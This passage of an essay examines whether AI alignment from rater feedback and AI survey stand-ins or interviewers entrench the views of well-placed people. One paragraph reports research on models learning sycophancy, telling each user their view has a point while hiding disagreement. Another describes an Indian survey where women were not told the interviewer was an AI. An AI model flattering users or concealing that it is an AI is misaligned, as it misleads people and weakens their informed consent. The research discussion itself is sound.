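Other evidence suggests that people who share a demographic label often give different ratings. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that in one set of safety ratings of AI-generated images, members of Generation X agreed with one another slightly less than with people outside their generation (0.233 against 0.242). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that even psychiatrists, who share a narrow profession, could not reliably agree on whether AI answers were therapeutically appropriate, because they worked from different clinical frameworks.

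Annotators' demographics seem to explain their ratings better on some tasks than on others. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographics were strongly related to ratings of toxic language but only weakly related to ratings of a chatbot's safety. When the relation is weak, a demographic quota adds few different opinions, though a demographically skewed pool of annotators may also do little harm.

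### Which quotas would help

A quota for wheelchair users would not have changed the taxi result, because the problem was which wheelchair users came. A quota would help if it reserved nine in ten of the group's seats for members who aren't well placed.

The developer could instead keep the same raters and adjust their weights. In the example, well-placed wheelchair users are 81 times more likely than others to become raters, so each rater who isn't well placed would have to count 81 times as much as one who is. In a group of 100 raters, the ten who aren't well placed would carry 90% of the weight. The group's estimate would then be only about as reliable as one from 12 people drawn at random, so it would be better to recruit more people.

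Either approach requires the developer to know each rater's income, schooling or housing, which many people don't like to disclose. The developer also has to know how common each situation is in the whole group, from a census or survey that reached the people the rating platform missed. There may be no good figure for people without a settled address.

Even when every category is the right size, an estimate will be biased if the people sampled within a category differ from those they stand for. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) makes this point about simulated survey respondents, but it applies equally to real ones. For example, a poor wheelchair user who does paid rating work online may know little about life without an internet connection. Adding categories helps only up to a point, since five characteristics with three levels each make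 243 combinations to fill.

I would rather set quotas for experience where possible. "Have you taken a bus in the past month?" is easier to answer than a question about income, and it gets closer to what the raters disagree about. But the developer would have to know that buses matter before recruiting anyone, and it might learn this only from the people it recruits. The developer could also recruit by moral values or rating habits, which earlier research found to predict safety ratings better than demographics do. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) warns that this information is costly to collect at scale.

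### Keeping the disagreement

Many researchers now prefer not to average raters' scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a method that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The list of sights would then get high scores from most raters and very low scores from a few, and a developer who saw the low scores could look into them. This seems a clear improvement for the first example, where the group agreed but the average hid its agreement.

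The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) covers other methods, which fit several reward functions. A developer can cluster raters by demographics or by how they rate, then fit one function to each cluster. But if the cluster is "wheelchair users," its function still averages the ratings within that group. With nine in ten of the group's raters well placed, 73% of the group prefers the taxi answer, so a chatbot trained especially for wheelchair users would recommend taxis.

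*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* borrows a better rule from elections with proportional representation. The developer keeps a limited set of reward functions, which must reflect the view of any large enough bloc of raters who agree. Nobody has to name the blocs in advance, so poorer wheelchair users could form their own if enough of them were raters. In the example, they are only 0.5% of all raters, so the set would need about 200 functions to guarantee that one reflects their view. If the raters who use wheelchairs were representative of wheelchair users, the poorer ones would be 4.5% of all raters, and 20-odd functions would be enough.

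*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a reward function to each rater, as a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions, and uses the raters' functions as the pool of potential members for a simulated jury. A jury seems fairer than an average because a minority can get a seat, but drawing jurors at random would reproduce the mix of people who did the rating. Groups underrepresented among the raters would therefore tend to be underrepresented on the jury.

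A chatbot can also learn each user's own preferences. That would solve the taxi problem for any bus rider who tells the chatbot what she needs. It doesn't help when an official asks what the city should build for wheelchair users, because the chatbot has then learned the official's preferences instead of theirs. Raters sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct answer that contradicts them, and models trained on their choices pick up the same bias. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model could therefore reflect a population's range of values while hiding the disagreement from each person who uses it. An administrator who doubts that the upper floors need automatic doors might hear that he has a point, while Elsabeth hears the same about her complaint.

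Preserving every disagreement would also preserve prejudice. In a paper arguing that developers should align AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, Mushkani and colleagues agree that preferences shouldn't be reduced to a single average. They also want a minimum set of non-negotiable rules, which would exclude many preferences people really have. Some such rules seem necessary, since a bloc of raters might want the chatbot to insult wheelchair users. But whoever writes the rules decides which minority opinions are legitimate, and the writers will probably be well placed.

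### The model as a spokesperson

If the official acts on the chatbot's answer, the chatbot in effect becomes a spokesperson for wheelchair users. They didn't authorize it, can't remove it, and can't contradict it because the conversation is private. Asking "How do you know?" exposed the trustee's ignorance of the upper floors, but it works less well on a chatbot, which can produce fluent reasons about doors without ever having waited at one.

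Some companies prompt a model to answer surveys as, say, a 35-year-old Black woman, and sell the results as a cheap substitute for interviews. Investors valued one such company, Simile, at $2 billion in 2026, according to a TechCrunch story cited in *Necessary for What?* (2026).

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares models with the people they were imitating. The researchers chose 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together, and recruited 3,200 people. Some answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered as members of each group, giving 100 responses to each question. The questions included what it is like to have that identity in America, what the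 person thinks about political issues such as immigration, and whether a message is offensive.

The first fault Wang and colleagues found is misportrayal, which means that a model's answers resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than the members' own answers. On the question about what life is like, they tested each of the four models with six measures of resemblance, giving 24 comparisons per group. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 for non-binary people. Asked to answer a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 kept bringing up eyesight. The models showed no such effect when asked whether messages were offensive.

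Wang and colleagues attribute this to the text that models learn from. Writers seldom state their own identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from an outsider. The highest count, 23 of 24, was for White people, who rarely mention their own race. So misportrayal isn't limited to marginalized groups, though it probably does more harm to people whom others have long spoken for.

The second fault, flattening, bears more directly on capture. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than real people's. When the researchers sorted responses into five categories, GPT-4's 100 answers to a question typically fell into only three. When asked to speak as a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored. The real participants differed over pronouns, and one used both "he" and "they." Flattening occurs because training rewards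 a model for producing likely text, and a group's less common members write less likely text.

Developers can partly fix these problems. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man," usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Increasing the randomness of its answers reduced flattening a little, but GPT-4 began producing nonsense before its answers were as varied as people's. If a developer only wants a wide range of ideas, randomly chosen personal details such as pets and favorite meals worked at least as well as demographic labels.

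Those four models date from 2023, and Wang and colleagues predicted that newer ones trained in the same way would have the same faults. Tests from 2026 mostly support this prediction. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for Black adults and Republicans. The report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that they also tended to exaggerate the differences between groups and to make some answers look almost universal.

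Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for missing people instead of wrong averages. They used two American surveys and treated each respondent's answers to 100 questions as one point. Then they measured how far each real person was from the nearest simulated one:

coverage gap = (distance to the nearest simulated person) / (distance to the nearest other real person).

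Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the measure focuses on the people who are hardest to match. A gap of 1 would mean the simulated people match the real ones as well as another real sample does. The six models in the main test scored between 1.20 and 1.37. All did worse than a crude program that drew each of a person's answers separately from the real totals. Stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came close to that program or beat it in some settings, but none matched a simple statistical model that also used the links between answers. Some models clustered around typical people and left unusual people with no counterpart.

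Unusual people are not necessarily disadvantaged. The closest thing to a test of capture is *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), which compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Overall, giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than using the models. On some questions, the models also erased real differences in groups' access to services, which an official would want to know about.

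This result shows that models represent the views of the badly off less accurately, but not that they substitute the views of the well placed. A researcher would also have to find that the errors lean toward the opinions of a group's richer or more educated members. Ratto found that different models can distort the same group's views in different directions on the same question, which doesn't look like a consistent lean.

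Still, researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times and compare its answers with a survey, which nobody does with a human spokesperson. Helen had no such check on whether Táíwò knew the neighborhood. The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked on Anthropic's public constitution, has begun building a test of whether models reproduce the spread of opinion within a group, including dissenting views, according to eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government*. But any such test needs a good survey of the group, and people are most tempted to use a model for the groups that surveys miss.

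### Interviewers instead of stand-ins

A model can also conduct the interviews. An AI system that speaks someone's language and calls at any hour could reach people who can't read a form, can't travel to a meeting, or live where no institution sends an interviewer. Translation could remove the requirement to read English, which limited OpenAI's consultation. This is the best argument that AI could reduce elite capture, because it changes who is consulted.

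Recruitment wouldn't have to be perfectly representative to change the result. In the taxi example, a well-placed wheelchair user was 81 times more likely than another to become a rater. If phone interviews cut this to 9 times, half the group's raters would be well placed instead of 90%. With the group's weight at 30%, support for the taxi answer would drop from 57% to 48.5%, and the buses would win.

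The most encouraging trial took place in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, in northern India, at the end of 2025. Maurya (2026), in *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, surveyed 315 married women, 38% of whom had no formal schooling. The ten questions became more sensitive as they went on, from age and education to menstruation, contraception and who decides whether to have another child. Some women answered a local volunteer who read from a paper form, some used a web form, and others spoke with an automated voice:

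| Method | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| Paper form, read aloud by a volunteer | 46% |
| Web form | 51% |
| Automated voice on a web page | 68% |
| Automated voice by phone | 74% |
| AI phone interview with respectful phrasing and reminders that questions were optional | 83% |
| The same, with local dialect and murmurs of attention | 89% |

These differences are large and come from women whom ordinary surveys serve badly. Privacy may partly explain them, since it could be easier to discuss contraception with a machine than with a local volunteer. But Maurya assigned the methods to volunteers by convenience, not at random, so other differences between the volunteers or districts could have contributed. The study also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and a woman who feels unable to refuse a polite voice may answer every question without telling the truth.

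Neither the women nor the health workers who helped design the interviews knew the voice belonged to an AI system. Maurya thought explaining it properly might take extra training, and accepts that the omission weakened the women's consent. We don't know whether the women would have been as open if they had known. Twenty-one local volunteers also supported the survey, so it doesn't show that an AI system can find such women on its own.

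Results elsewhere are weaker or opposite. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak with an AI interviewer, type to it, or choose between the two. More people dropped out when they had to speak, and most of those with a choice preferred to type. Voice interviews help people who can't read but put off many who can, so a survey meant to reach both groups should offer a choice.

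AI interviews seem good enough to be useful. In a small pilot that randomly assigned university students to a human or an AI interviewer, *AInterviewer* (2026) found that the AI interviews produced more text in total. The human interviews drew slightly more specific answers (3.8 against 3.5), a difference that could be due to chance. But students who can give an interview in English are hardly the people institutions fail to hear. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports a phone trial in which 70 of 104 American panel members answered at least one call. That sample is too small to show whether such calls bring in underrepresented groups, and everyone in it had already joined a survey panel.

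Good evidence shows that AI interviewers can keep some people talking, but there is little evidence on whether they reach people who would otherwise be left out. To take part, a person needs a phone, a private place to use it and a reason to trust the caller. In a household with one phone, the person who controls it may decide who gets interviewed.

The interview also has to let people say what they want to say. In the basic phone version of the Indian survey, a language model checked whether each spoken answer matched one of the preset options, and the system repeated the question if it didn't. Nasreen's remark that her neighbors had stopped lending to one another would have failed that check. An open interview would record it, but thousands of such recordings would then have to be summarized, and a model that favors likely text might leave her remark out, as the clerks did. The system could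 at least call her back, read her the summary and ask what was missing.
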